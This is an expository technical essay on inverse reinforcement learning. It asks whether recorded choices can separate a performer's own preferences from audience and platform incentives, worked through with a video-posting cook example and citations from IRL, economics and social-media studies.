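# Separating a performer's own goals from audience and platform incentives in a recovered reward

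## Recovered rewards and the three motives behind a recorded performance

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. An observer records a person's choices, assumes a rule for how wants lead to choices, and searches for wants that would have produced the recorded ones. The result is a reward function, which assigns each act a number for how much the person gains from it. Cognitive scientists use a similar approach called inverse planning, and economists were estimating preferences from choices before either field existed. The term "inverse reasoning" covers all three.

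Methods that recover a reward from behavior are hard to apply to people who record themselves for an audience. A performance here means an act that someone chooses and records while expecting others to see it. A cook who films recipes for a video platform chooses what to make partly for their own reasons, partly for the response they expect from viewers, and partly for what they will get from the platform's algorithm or payment scheme. The reward that explains a performance mixes these three motives, and the question is whether an observer can separate them.

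Engineers already build machines that learn human goals from video. In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, Verghese and Atkeson (2026) trained a model on first-person recordings of household tasks, treated its predictions of how objects move as the demonstrators' preferences, and rewarded a robot for matching them. People doing chores have little reason to perform for an audience, but engineers hope to move on to "in-the-wild videos" (*TimeRewarder*, 2025), and many of those are performances. The usual checks on learned rewards would probably miss the difference, because they do not even show whether a reward tracks task completion, as Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods.

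### Reward, policy and planner

A reward function assigns each act in each situation a number representing everything the person gets out of the act, whether pleasure, pride or money. A policy gives the probability that the person takes each act in each situation. Suppose a cook can post either a quiet recipe video or a stunt video, such as one with a flaming pan and a near miss, and posts the stunt 62 times out of 100. The cook's policy is then 0.62 for the stunt and 0.38 for the quiet recipe. An observer can estimate the policy by counting videos but cannot see the reward.

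In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward and a machine learns by trial and error a policy that collects as much of it as possible. This suits chess, where the reward can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but not most tasks. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) repeats an older complaint that the method gives no guidance on what reward would teach a robot to "clean a table or scramble an egg". Inverse reinforcement learning starts with people who can already scramble eggs and tries to infer what reward their behavior serves.

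To infer the cook's reward from the recordings, an observer has to assume a planner. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines a planner as a function that turns a reward into a policy, and includes in it all of the person's rationality, irrationality and bias. A greedy planner picks the act with the highest immediate reward, and an anti-greedy planner picks the act with the lowest. If the cook posts the stunt every time, an observer who assumes the greedy planner concludes that the cook likes stunts, while one who assumes the anti-greedy planner concludes that the cook hates them. The recordings are consistent with both planners, though no sensible person would assume the second.

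### From choices to a reward

Most current methods assume softmax choice, a planner under which the probability of an act is proportional to the exponential of its value. For a single choice among acts with rewards r(a),

π(a) = exp(r(a)/σ) / Σ exp(r(b)/σ),

where π(a) is the probability of act a, the sum runs over all available acts b, and σ measures how noisy the choice is. With σ close to zero, the person nearly always takes the best act. With σ very large, they pick almost at random.

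Economists and machine-learning researchers derived this rule from different assumptions. In economics, Daniel McFadden (1973) and John Rust (1987) assumed that people always choose what is best for them at the moment, but that each option also carries a private shock that the observer cannot see, such as the cook's mood or a sore back. If the shocks follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the choices look random from outside and their frequencies follow the softmax formula. Machine-learning researchers get the same formula by assuming instead that the person receives a bonus for varied behavior, measured as entropy. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that no record of behavior can distinguish the two accounts when their scales match. The economic account is easier to believe of a cook, and Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy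 of their own policies.

Taking logarithms of the formula gives the step on which the rest depends:

log[π(a)/π(b)] = (r(a) − r(b)) / σ.

The left side is the log-odds of one act against another, which the observer can compute from counts. The right side is a difference in reward. For the cook, 0.62 against 0.38 gives odds of about 1.63, whose logarithm is about 0.49. The stunt's reward is therefore about half a σ higher than the quiet recipe's. The unit is a convention because the observer sees only the ratio of reward to noise, so a cook with twice the reward difference and twice the noise would post the same videos at the same rate. From here on, σ equals 1.

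Recovering a reward takes more work when choices have long-term consequences. Today's stunt may bring followers who make next month's videos pay better, so the value in the softmax formula becomes the immediate reward plus the discounted value of everything the person expects to follow. Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed a widely used method for this case, called maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The observer describes each act by measurable features, writes the reward as a weighted sum of them, and guesses the initial weights. The observer then computes the softmax policy of someone who plans ahead using those weights, calculates how much of each feature that policy would accumulate, and compares the totals with those in the recordings. For example, if real drivers cover more highway miles than the simulated ones, the observer raises the weight on highway miles.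 The observer repeats these steps until the totals match, at which point the weights are also those that make the recorded behavior most likely.

Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart and colleagues applied an early version to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in held-out data. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. So the method works for prediction, at least for drivers. But a driver choosing a route has no viewers, so nobody had to ask how much of the driver's reward was due to an audience.

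### Early history and the meaning of "identifiable"

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem of recovering a reward from behavior to control theory, where Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether one could recover an optimal controller's cost function by observing the controller. Economists took up the same question for human utility in the 1970s. Stuart Russell brought it into machine learning with an abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). He already recognized that the problem is ill-posed, because even perfect knowledge of optimal behavior does not determine the reward.

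Two years later Andrew Ng and Russell published three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They had two uses in mind, building machines that learn skills from an expert and finding out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, pursues. They ran into a problem they called degeneracy, which is that a large set of rewards all make the observed behavior optimal. The simplest of these gives every act the same reward. If nothing matters to the cook, any record of posting fits. From the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell picked the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. They fairly called this a heuristic, since it produces a usable answer but gives no reason to think that the person holds that reward and not another. Researchers now also study the whole "feasible set", which *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement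 Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) describes as the rewards that fit a policy under a given model of behavior.

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind, together with stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. This definition sets aside the problem of having too few observations. Cao and colleagues make this explicit by noting that, given a long enough record, one can estimate the policy to any accuracy by simple counting, leaving only the logical question of which rewards could have produced it.

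The cook's 62% policy results from total rewards of 3 for the quiet recipe and 3.5 for the stunt, but also from 0 and 0.5, or from −0.97 and −0.47. The last pair are the logarithms of the two choice probabilities. Rawat and Rust mention using such logarithms as a trivial estimator, because they fit any behavior perfectly. Given softmax choice and a known σ, we can identify the half-point difference between the rewards but not their level. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this particular ambiguity as harmless, since adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the person's ranking of acts.

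Behavior leaves more of the reward undetermined when choices are linked over time. With n situations and k acts in each, a reward function has n × k numbers, while a policy has only n × (k − 1) independent ones, because the probabilities in each situation must add up to one. That leaves n numbers free. In a single choice, the one free number is the overall level of reward. Across many linked situations, an observer can use the free numbers to trade immediate reward against future reward without changing the predicted behavior. Cao and colleagues consider separating these two the fundamental challenge of the field.

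An observer who only wants to copy the cook doesn't need to know which reward in the feasible set is the cook's own, since they all reproduce the same videos. The difference matters to someone who wants to predict what the cook would do under other circumstances. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change how they make decisions when government policy changes, so their past behavior alone is a poor guide to how they will behave under a new policy. Cao and colleagues give the same reason for wanting to find the specific reward people respond to, rather than just any reward that fits their behavior.

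### The three parts of the reward

The reward behind a performance, on the model used from here on, is a sum of three parts:

r(a) = u(a) + αm(a) + κg(a).

The total reward of act a, r(a), drives the performer's choice. Own utility, u(a), is the part that belongs to the performer alone. Audience response, m(a), is the reaction the performer expects from viewers, such as laughter, praise or comments, and the audience weight α is how much that reaction counts in the choice. Platform reward, g(a), is the reach, privileges or money the performer expects the platform to give for the act, and the platform weight κ is how much that reward counts. Because m and g are expectations, a cook who wrongly believes that viewers love stunts acts on that belief rather than on their actual taste.

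The sum is an assumption. It rules out, for example, a cook who enjoys a stunt only when a crowd is laughing, because that enjoyment belongs to neither u nor m alone. It also counts later benefits, such as followers who will watch next month, as part of today's m and g, which keeps the example to a single choice.

As a working definition, own utility is how the performer would rank the acts if nobody watched and no platform rewarded them. This definition is open to doubt, because pleasing an audience may be one of some performers' own goals. The numbers below show how strongly the performer prefers one act to another, as well as the order, on the scale that softmax choice provides.

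The cook's two options have these values, with α and κ both equal to 0.5:

| Video | Own utility u | Audience response m | Platform reward g | Total r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet recipe | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3 |
| Stunt | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 + 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 |

The stunt has a total reward of 3.5 and the quiet recipe has 3, so under softmax choice the cook posts the stunt with probability exp(3.5) / (exp(3) + exp(3.5)), or about 62%. Privately, the cook prefers the quiet recipe by two points, and would choose it about 88% of the time with no audience or platform.

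An observer who leaves viewers and the platform out of the model will recover the half-point difference correctly but misread it as the performer's taste for stunts. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers infer people's reasons for choosing routes and daily activities, warns more generally that when a model omits something that shapes behavior, the learned reward can include the effect of what was omitted.

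The mistake shows only when circumstances change. Suppose the platform stops rewarding videos, while viewers react as before. The quiet recipe is now worth 2.5 and the stunt 1.5, so the cook switches to posting the quiet recipe about 73% of the time. An observer who attributed the half point to taste would have predicted no change.

### Three questions

Whether anyone can do better than that observer depends on what they know and what they can watch. In the most favorable case, the observer knows that the planner is softmax choice and has unlimited recordings of the cook's posts. Even then, a short proof shows that recordings from a single setting determine only differences in the total reward, which isn't enough to split it into its three parts.

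Real observers seldom know what a performer believes about viewers or the platform's algorithm, and they do not know the planner either. A cook might post stunts because they overestimate the applause, or because the prospect of quick applause outweighs a preference they would stand by on reflection. Armstrong and Mindermann show that with no restrictions on the planner, every reward function is compatible with every policy.

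Further data could help if it shows the cook in different settings. A setting is a combination of audience and platform rules under which an observer sees behavior, such as off camera, among friends only, or on a public feed. Cao and colleagues prove that if a person follows a softmax policy, observing them with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments can determine that reward up to a constant. Their theorem concerns the reward as a whole, not its division into motives, but it suggests comparing behavior across settings. The cook's own utility may stay the same from one setting to the next while the audience and the platform's rewards change. If an observer can count on that, the comparison could help separate the cook's own utility from the other motives.

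## Why recorded choices reveal only the sum of the motives

Recordings from a single public feed are not enough to separate the cook's motives, which is why comparing settings can be worthwhile. Suppose the observer has unlimited recordings, knows that the cook follows softmax choice, and knows what viewer response and platform reward the cook expects for every video. The only unknowns are then the cook's own utility u and the two weights, α and κ, and the recordings do not determine any of them.

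### Own utility can offset any change in the weights

Choose any other weights, α′ and κ′, and give the performer a different own utility:

u′(a) = u(a) + (α − α′)m(a) + (κ − κ′)g(a).

The new own utility then cancels whatever the new weights add to an act or take away from it, so the total reward is u′ + α′m + κ′g = u + αm + κg = r for every act. Softmax choice depends only on r, so a performer with u′, α′ and κ′ has the same policy as one with u, α and κ. More recordings cannot help the observer tell the two performers apart, because they only improve the estimate of the policy that both share.

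Two false accounts show how much the possible explanations of the cook's motives can differ. The "stunt lover" cares about neither viewers nor the platform. The "crowd-pleaser" cares about viewers twice as much as the real cook does, and dislikes stunts even more.

| Account | α | κ | Own utility (quiet, stunt) | Total reward (quiet, stunt) | Stunts on the feed | Stunts off camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
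| Real cook | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2, 0 | 3, 3.5 | 62% | 12% |
| Stunt lover | 0 | 0 | 3, 3.5 | 3, 3.5 | 62% | 62% |
| Crowd-pleaser | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5, −1.5 | 3, 3.5 | 62% | 5% |

All three accounts fit the recordings perfectly, but they predict different behavior off camera, where only the cook's own utility remains. The stunt lover is the simplest account because it needs one motive, while the real cook has three. An observer who prefers simple explanations would choose it and overestimate the cook's private stunts by a factor of five.

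The observer can narrow the range on one side with the commonsense assumption that the cook does not dislike applause or reach. Viewers favor the stunt by 2 points and the platform favors it by 3, so under any account that fits the recordings, the stunt's private advantage over the quiet recipe is 0.5 − 2α′ − 3κ′. If neither weight is negative, the advantage is at most 0.5, and the cook would choose stunts off camera at most 62% of the time. The assumption sets no lower limit, because large enough weights bring that percentage arbitrarily close to zero.

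Recording more kinds of video doesn't separate the motives either. With k kinds, the log-odds give k − 1 differences in total reward, but the unknowns are k − 1 differences in own utility plus the two weights. There are therefore two more unknowns than equations for any k. If the cook starts filming taste tests, the observer gets one new difference in total reward and one new unknown, which is how much the cook privately likes taste tests.

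### Audience and platform weights tend to move together

Suppose the observer somehow learns the cook's own utility. The remaining unknowns are the two weights, and the 62% gives one equation for them. The stunt's total advantage of 0.5 must equal its private disadvantage of 2 plus what viewers and the platform contribute:

0.5 = −2 + 2α + 3κ, so 2α + 3κ = 2.5.

The real cook's weights of 0.5 and 0.5 satisfy this. So do α = 1.25 and κ = 0, for a cook who cares only about viewers, and α = 0 and κ ≈ 0.83, for one who cares only about the platform. If the platform stopped rewarding videos and viewers reacted as before, the cook who cares only about viewers would go on posting stunts 62% of the time, while the cook who cares only about the platform would drop to 12%.

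With own utility known, a third kind of video does supply a second equation. It helps only if the platform's reward for that video is out of line with the viewers' response. The cook's numbers happen to satisfy g = 1.5m − 0.5. If the platform calculates its reward from engagement by that rule for every video, then

αm + κg = (α + 1.5κ)m − 0.5κ.

The last term is the same for all videos, so it doesn't affect the choice. The recordings therefore determine only α + 1.5κ, which is 1.25, and every additional kind of video gives the same equation.

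Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Two sets of weights produce the same behavior exactly when their difference lies in the kernel of the Hessian, a matrix that measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights change. The kernel contains the directions in which the fit does not worsen. For a single choice, the Hessian is the covariance matrix of the features across the person's choices. For the cook's two videos, with m and g as the features, it is 0.235 times the matrix with rows (4, 6) and (6, 9). Multiplying that matrix by (3, −2) gives zero, so adding 3 to α for every 2 subtracted from κ keeps 2α + 3κ at 2.5 and does not affect the fit.

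If the platform followed engagement closely but not exactly, that direction would have a little curvature and the weights would be identifiable in principle, but the observer would need more recordings than most cooks post. The variance of an estimate in a given direction is inversely proportional to the number of recordings times the curvature, so a direction with a hundredth of the curvature needs a hundred times as many recordings for the same precision.

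Real platforms tie the two terms together. On Reddit, upvotes and downvotes determine how visible a post is, and some communities let people post only if their accumulated votes exceed a minimum (Yuan, Schneider and Rizoiu, *Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). An upvote therefore expresses a viewer's approval, gives the post a bit more reach and brings its author closer to being allowed to post in those communities. Audience reactions also depend on the platform, since viewers can react only to what it shows them. LinkedIn's *Feedback Shaping* project (2021) began with the idea that creators post more when they receive feedback, and its engineers changed the newsfeed ranking to give them more of it.

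Economists sometimes merge the two motives on purpose. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models a creator's payoff as a benefit that rises with total viewer attention, minus the cost of effort. The platform's algorithm determines how much attention each creator gets. The benefit includes sponsorships and outside sales as well as satisfaction, influence and career advancement. Sponsorship is hard to assign to either motive, even in principle, because sponsors usually pay for reach, which depends on both the platform's ranking and the viewers. Chen and colleagues cite a forecast that sponsorship will make up 59% of American creators' social media revenue in 2026, compared with 24.4% for payments from platforms.

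The terms can separate in Chen and colleagues' model when the platform pays creators directly. Under a mild condition, the platform's best policy is then to motivate less able creators with exposure alone and, above a certain level of ability, to hold exposure fixed and add money. A creator above that level could earn more by making a better video without gaining viewers, so that creator's choices would carry some information about κ apart from α.

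### Rewards that depend on the viewers' reaction

The audience response m is the average reaction the cook expects, but actual reactions vary, and the cook may care about each of them. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly how much of the reward remains undetermined in this case. Their reward, R(s, a, s′), can depend on the situation s, the act a and the next situation s′. For a performer, the next situation can include how viewers reacted and what the platform did with the video.

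Suppose viewers laugh at half of the cook's stunts and shrug at the other half. The cook's reward might be 7 for a laugh and 0 for a shrug, 3.5 for both if the cook doesn't care how viewers react, or even 0 for a laugh and 7 for a shrug. All three rewards average 3.5, and because the cook has to choose a video before anyone responds to it, they all lead to the same policy. Changing one of these rewards into another is an example of what Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, which moves reward among the possible results of an act while keeping the act's average the same.

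The compensating change in own utility is a special case. The cook's reward is u(a) + αx, where x is the actual reaction and m(a) is its average. Replacing α with α′ and u with u + (α − α′)m changes the reward for individual reactions, but not the average over reactions. The same argument works for κ if x is what the platform gives.

Rewards that fit the same recordings can give a stunt different values once the viewers change. Suppose the viewers tire of stunts and laugh at only a quarter of them. The cook who gets 7 from a laugh and 0 from a shrug now values a stunt at 1.75, while the cook who doesn't care about reactions still values it at 3.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any number, some reward fits the old recordings perfectly and gives the stunt that value after the change. For example, a reward of 210.5 for a laugh and −203.5 for a shrug averages 3.5 under the old viewers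 and −100 under the new ones.

This is implausible for a cook, and an observer can rule it out by assuming that the cook gives the viewers' response the same weight in every video. But the recordings still don't determine the size of that weight. Skalse and colleagues also note that S′-redistribution disappears if the reward depends only on the situation and the act. This is of limited help, because a reward of that form has already averaged the viewers' reactions into a single number for each act. Rawat and Rust mention a more encouraging proof that observing behavior in environments with sufficiently different dynamics can guarantee that a learned reward transfers to new environments, even if the reward isn't fully identified.

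Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons between possible sequences of events, with softmax noise in the answers, determine the reward for everything that can actually happen. Posting is a poor source of information here because it leaves out some of those comparisons. A researcher could ask the cook to compare a stunt that gets a laugh with the same stunt when it gets a shrug, but the cook never faces that choice when posting to a public feed.

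### Followers and the value of the future

Skalse and colleagues prove that a softmax policy leaves exactly two kinds of change open, S′-redistribution and potential shaping. Potential shaping applies when today's act affects tomorrow's situation, and it trades immediate reward against future reward. Take the situation s to be the cook's follower count. For any function Φ of the follower count, known as a potential, define

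r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − βE[Φ(s′)],

where β is the discount factor, which says how much the cook values next month's reward relative to this month's, and E is the average over the follower counts that might result. A cook with reward r̃ behaves exactly like a cook with reward r.

Kang gives a short proof. Under softmax choice with planning, the value of an act is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + βE[V(s′)], where V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, b)).

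If the value of every act in a situation rises by the same amount, V rises by that amount too. Suppose that changing the reward to r̃ raises the value of every act in each situation s by Φ(s). The discounted expected future value then rises by βE[Φ(s′)], which cancels the −βE[Φ(s′)] in the new reward and leaves Q(s, a) + Φ(s). This matches the assumed value, and because the equation for Q has only one solution, it is the new value. All acts in a situation therefore gain the same amount, so the softmax probabilities do not change. Kang credits the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002) with showing that, for rewards that depend only on the situation and the act, no other change leaves behavior the same.

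Suppose β is 0.9 and the cook's channel is either small or large, and stays large once it becomes large. A stunt makes a small channel large with probability 0.3, and a quiet recipe with probability 0.1. Let Φ be 0 for a small channel and 10 for a large one. The formula then subtracts 2.7 from the reward for a stunt on the small channel and 0.9 from the reward for a quiet recipe there, and it adds 1 to the reward for any video on the large channel. Compared with the old cook, the new cook likes stunts on the small channel 1.8 points less relative to quiet recipes, but enjoys having a large following.

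These two changes cancel exactly. One extra point per video forever is worth 10 points at this discount factor. The stunt raises the chance of getting it by 0.2, which is worth 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8 points. So even an observer who knows how many followers each video brings cannot tell from the recordings whether a cook likes stunts or likes them less and makes them to gain followers.

Economists usually deal with potential shaping by fixing the reward of one "anchor" act in every situation. In John Rust's study of when a bus company replaces its engines, the anchor was replacement, whose cost was part of the model. Kang proves that an anchor is enough to identify the whole reward. For the cook, the natural anchor is posting nothing, with a reward of zero at any follower count. This assumes that the cook takes no pleasure in having followers on a day without a video, but whether that is true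 is part of what the observer wants to know. The anchor also identifies only the total reward, so the cook's own utility can still offset any change in the weights.

Machine-learning researchers have tried to learn the reward and the potential separately from the same data. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a classifier learns to distinguish the person's real behavior from simulated behavior, and its score has one part for the reward and another for the potential. Kang shows that this recovers the reward only under demanding conditions. One is that each act has a single certain result, but audiences don't respond that predictably. Another is that the reward depends on the situation and not on the act. A cook who met that condition might care about having followers but not about whether they came for soup or for fire, so own utility would have nothing to describe.

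Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) present the closest published model to the three-part reward in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*. In their model, an agent's reward is its own intrinsic reward plus a weight times the average intrinsic reward of the others in its group. The weight is positive for an altruistic agent and negative for a spiteful one. They prove that when all the observations come from one group, even an observer who knows the weights can recover the intrinsic rewards only up to potential shaping. They address this by observing the same agents in different groups, which resembles watching a performer in different settings. However, their agents know one another's intrinsic rewards, while a cook has to guess what strangers will like.

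### When the total is enough

Some uses of a recovered reward do not require separating the motives. By Skalse and colleagues' test, the data are sufficient to answer a question if and only if all the rewards that would produce those data lead to the same answer.

Predicting what the cook will post on the same feed next month and imitating the cook there both pass the test, because all the rewards that fit the recordings lead to the same policy.

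Recorded choices are not enough to predict private behavior, because the real cook, the stunt lover and the crowd-pleaser do stunts off camera 12%, 62% and 5% of the time. They are also not enough to act for the cook in private. An assistant program that planned the cook's free Sunday using the stunt lover's utility would buy lighter fluid, while one that used the real cook's would buy vegetables for soup. Whether such an assistant should also respect the cook's wish for applause depends on whether that wish is one of the cook's goals or a bias.

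Villin and Dimitrakakis demonstrated this kind of failure in simulation. When they used rewards recovered without separating intrinsic reward from altruism to generate more altruistic behavior, the resulting policies could be hostile to the other agents. A reward that reproduces behavior well can still be a bad basis for deciding what would benefit anyone.

Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from an ambiguous object is at least as ambiguous as the object itself. So if the policy does not determine how the total reward divides among the motives, even a better algorithm cannot recover that division from the policy.

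### Rewards recovered from social media accounts

Researchers have applied inverse reinforcement learning to social media accounts, mostly to catch propagandists. *Detecting Troll Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Luceri, Giordano and Ferrara, 2020) compared 342 Twitter accounts that the US Congress had linked to a Russian "troll farm" with 1,981 ordinary accounts from around the 2016 election. At each step, the researchers recorded how other people had just responded to the account (retweet, reply or nothing) and what the account did next (tweet, retweet, reply or nothing), which gives 12 combinations. They estimated a reward for each combination, separately for every account, as a weighted sum of five yes-or-no features. Two features recorded whether the account had just received a retweet or a reply, and three recorded whether it then tweeted, retweeted or replied.

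A classifier that used these 12 rewards ranked a random troll as more suspicious than a random ordinary user about 89% of the time. Trolls had higher rewards for posting original tweets, whatever response they had just received. Ordinary users had a higher weight on being retweeted, and Luceri and colleagues suggest that they may care more about other people's esteem.

That weight is the closest these studies come to an estimate of α, but each of the 12 rewards still adds the motives together. Luceri and colleagues obtained the weight by assuming that a retweet is worth the same whatever the account does next, which lets the model distinguish a liking for retweets from a liking for tweeting. This divides the reward by event rather than motive. A retweet is a compliment that also puts the tweet in front of more people, so its weight mixes the audience's part of the reward with the platform's.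 The weight on tweeting includes any pleasure in writing tweets, any wage for doing so, and any response that the features leave out, such as likes.

Geissler and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Analyzing the Strategy of Propaganda using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to accounts that spread pro-Russian messages after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. They distinguished supportive replies from opposing ones, which gave 16 rewards per account. Human accounts had higher rewards for acting after opposing replies, and bots for acting after supportive ones. They interpret the rewards as a strategy for spreading propaganda rather than as private goals, which is the safer reading. About 11% of the 642 accounts they could classify were bots, and the method produced a reward function for those too. Bots presumably have no private wishes, so a reward function that fits an account's behavior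 is little evidence of what anyone privately wants.

Yuan and colleagues studied 662 Reddit users through 5.9 million interactions over six years. They defined 12 situations, such as having just received a disagreeing reply, and 6 actions, such as starting a thread or posting an agreeing reply. For each user, they fitted a reward with a neural network and calculated the resulting policy. They then grouped users by policy rather than by reward. One of the five groups contained 124 "Disagreers", who often post disagreeing replies and seldom wait for an answer. Yuan and colleagues describe them as users "whose purpose seems to be to disagree with others".

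The data support the description of what Disagreers do better than the claim about why they do it. Disagreers were more common in communities about news and politics and absent from those about memes and Minecraft. People who enjoy arguing would go where the arguments are, but people who want upvotes from like-minded onlookers would disagree in the same places. So would people who want reach, since votes also determine visibility. The total reward for a disagreeing reply could be the same in all three cases.

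Recovered rewards may not be necessary for detecting propagandists. In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) analyzed 12,064 Reddit users, including 99 accounts that Reddit had linked to the same Russian organization. They trained one classifier on policies derived from recovered rewards and another on counts of how often each user took each action in each situation. On macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives trolls and ordinary users equal weight, the reward-based policies scored 93.4% and the counts 93.9%. With only the first three actions of each account, the scores were 88.9% and 91.4%. Because they were studying behavior on the same platform, the counts already estimated the policy directly, and recovering a reward first had little to add.

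## Performers who act on beliefs about their audience

The proofs so far assumed that the observer knows what response the cook expects for every video. Real observers usually know only the response each video got. If the cook guessed wrong, an observer who uses the like counts in place of the expected response m will fit the model to the wrong numbers.

### Weight and expectation enter as a product

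Suppose the observer knows the cook's own utility and the platform's contribution, but not the audience weight α or the response the cook expects. The stunt's total advantage is 0.5. Its private disadvantage is 2 and the platform adds 1.5, so the audience must contribute the rest:

αΔm = 0.5 + 2 − 1.5 = 1,

where Δm is how much better a response the cook expects for the stunt than for the quiet recipe. The recordings determine this product but not its factors. A cook who cares little about viewers but expects a huge response posts the same videos as one who cares a lot and expects a modest response.

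| Cook | α | Δm | αΔm | Stunts now | Stunts after learning that Δm is really 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real cook | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 62% | 62% |
| Cool optimist | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 62% | 43% |
| Eager pessimist | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 62% | 97% |

Each of the three cooks also chooses stunts 12% of the time off camera, so an observer can predict their private behavior without resolving the ambiguity. The ambiguity matters when the cooks learn something about their viewers, because the same accurate news leads the optimist to post fewer stunts and the pessimist to post many more.

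Observing more kinds of video helps a little. An observer who knows the cook's own utility and the platform's part can work out αm for every kind of video, up to a constant. This shows, for example, whether the cook expects the stunt to beat the quiet recipe by twice as much as the taste test does. The scale of the expected responses remains unknown, because multiplying them all by ten and dividing α by ten leaves αm the same. The same argument applies to κ and g, since a cook who has never seen the platform's ranking rules has to guess what they reward.

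Using actual responses in place of expected ones can also distort the estimate of own utility. If the observer knows α and κ but uses the actual response, the estimate is

û(a) = u(a) + α(m(a) − actual response to a).

If the cook overestimates how much viewers like taste tests by 2 points, and α is 0.5, the observer will credit the cook with an extra point of private fondness for taste tests. Such mistakes are realistic, because in a field experiment, users of a Japanese question-and-answer site misread approval.

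An observer could measure m by asking the cook what response each video will get, but would still need to know the cook's own utility to calculate α. If the cook expects a 10-point advantage for the stunt, and the audience's contribution is 1, then α is 0.1. If the cook's own utility is unknown, a change in it can still offset any change in α, because that proof works for any expected responses, including ones the cook has reported.

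### Acting for an observer who infers goals

Viewers also respond to what a video seems to reveal about the person in it. A stunt may suggest that the cook is brave or desperate for attention. A performer who anticipates these inferences can choose acts to produce the ones they want. Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, built an algorithm that chooses animated characters' actions in this way.

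The algorithm starts with a simulated viewer who does inverse planning. The viewer considers each goal a character might have, works out how likely the observed action would be under that goal, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal).

A softmax choice model gives the probability of an action given a goal. The algorithm then searches for the actions that make the viewer most confident of a chosen goal.

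One of their examples is a baby in a room with a candy and a cupcake. Suppose a baby who wants the cupcake goes south 60% of the time and west 40%, while one who wants the candy goes south 90% and west 10%. If a viewer who starts out undecided sees the baby go south, the chance that it wants the cupcake is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9), or 40%. If the baby goes west, the chance is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. An actor playing a baby who wants the cupcake should therefore go west, although a real baby with that goal would more often go south.

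Chandra and colleagues tested the method in a simulated kitchen with a robot and a weak, living cube of cheese. Each character may want to reach a colored tile. The robot's reward is its own utility plus the cheese's reward multiplied by a weight between −3 and 3, which is positive for a helpful robot and negative for a hostile one.

When a helpful robot followed its best policy, it often looked indifferent. In one animation, the cheese reached its tile unaided and the robot went to its own tile. The algorithm instead produced a robot that pushed the cheese to its tile and then stepped back. The hostile robot it produced blocked the cheese's tile but never stood on it, since standing there could suggest that the robot wanted the tile for itself.

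The researchers showed both kinds of animation to 98 people. Among viewers of the optimized animations, 73% recognized when a robot was helping, compared with 6% for ordinary planning. For hostile robots, the figures were 62% and 29%. The two methods showed indifference equally well.

In a second test, 35 people watched a hopping lamp pull a light box uphill, with movements that the researchers had optimized to make the box look heavy. About 96% of viewers judged this box heavier than an equally light one pulled without any faked effort, and 69% judged it heavier than a box that weighed five times as much. The viewers did not know that the lamps could mime, so the result applies to audiences who assume the movement is genuine.

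An observer who used ordinary inverse planning on the kitchen animations would make the same mistake as those viewers. They would infer that the robot wants to help, although the algorithm chose its movements only to look helpful. The search gives no weight to an actor's private preferences, so it describes an extreme performer for whom only the audience matters. It also assumes a known model of how viewers reason. Asking a real performer what they expect viewers to infer would reveal the impression they want to give, but not whether a cook who wants to look fearless actually is.

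### When different tastes lead to the same act

Economists study similar behavior with signalling models, in which people know that others will use their actions to infer something hidden about them. *A Theory of Conformity* (Bernheim, 1994) models people who care about both their own enjoyment and their status. Status depends on what others believe about a person's tastes, which they can infer only from the person's actions. In the model, when people care enough about status, many with different tastes choose the same action.

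Patel and Cartwright (2009), in *Social Norms and Naïve Beliefs*, work through a special case. Each worker has a type t between 0 and 20, which is the number of hours they would privately like to work each day. Others most admire a worker of type 10, since they consider lower types lazy and think higher types neglect their families. A worker of type t who works h hours, and whom others take for type b, gets

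−(h − t)² − w(10 − b)²,

where w is the weight on esteem. If others are unsure of the type, the second term is an average over the types they consider possible.

With w at 0.25, every type works a different number of hours. For example, a worker of type 5 works 6.5 hours, and an observer who understands the model can infer the type from the hours. With w at 1.25, there is an equilibrium in which everyone from type 2 to type 20 works 10.5 hours. Economists call this pooling. An observer who sees someone work 10.5 hours learns only that their type is between 2 and 20.

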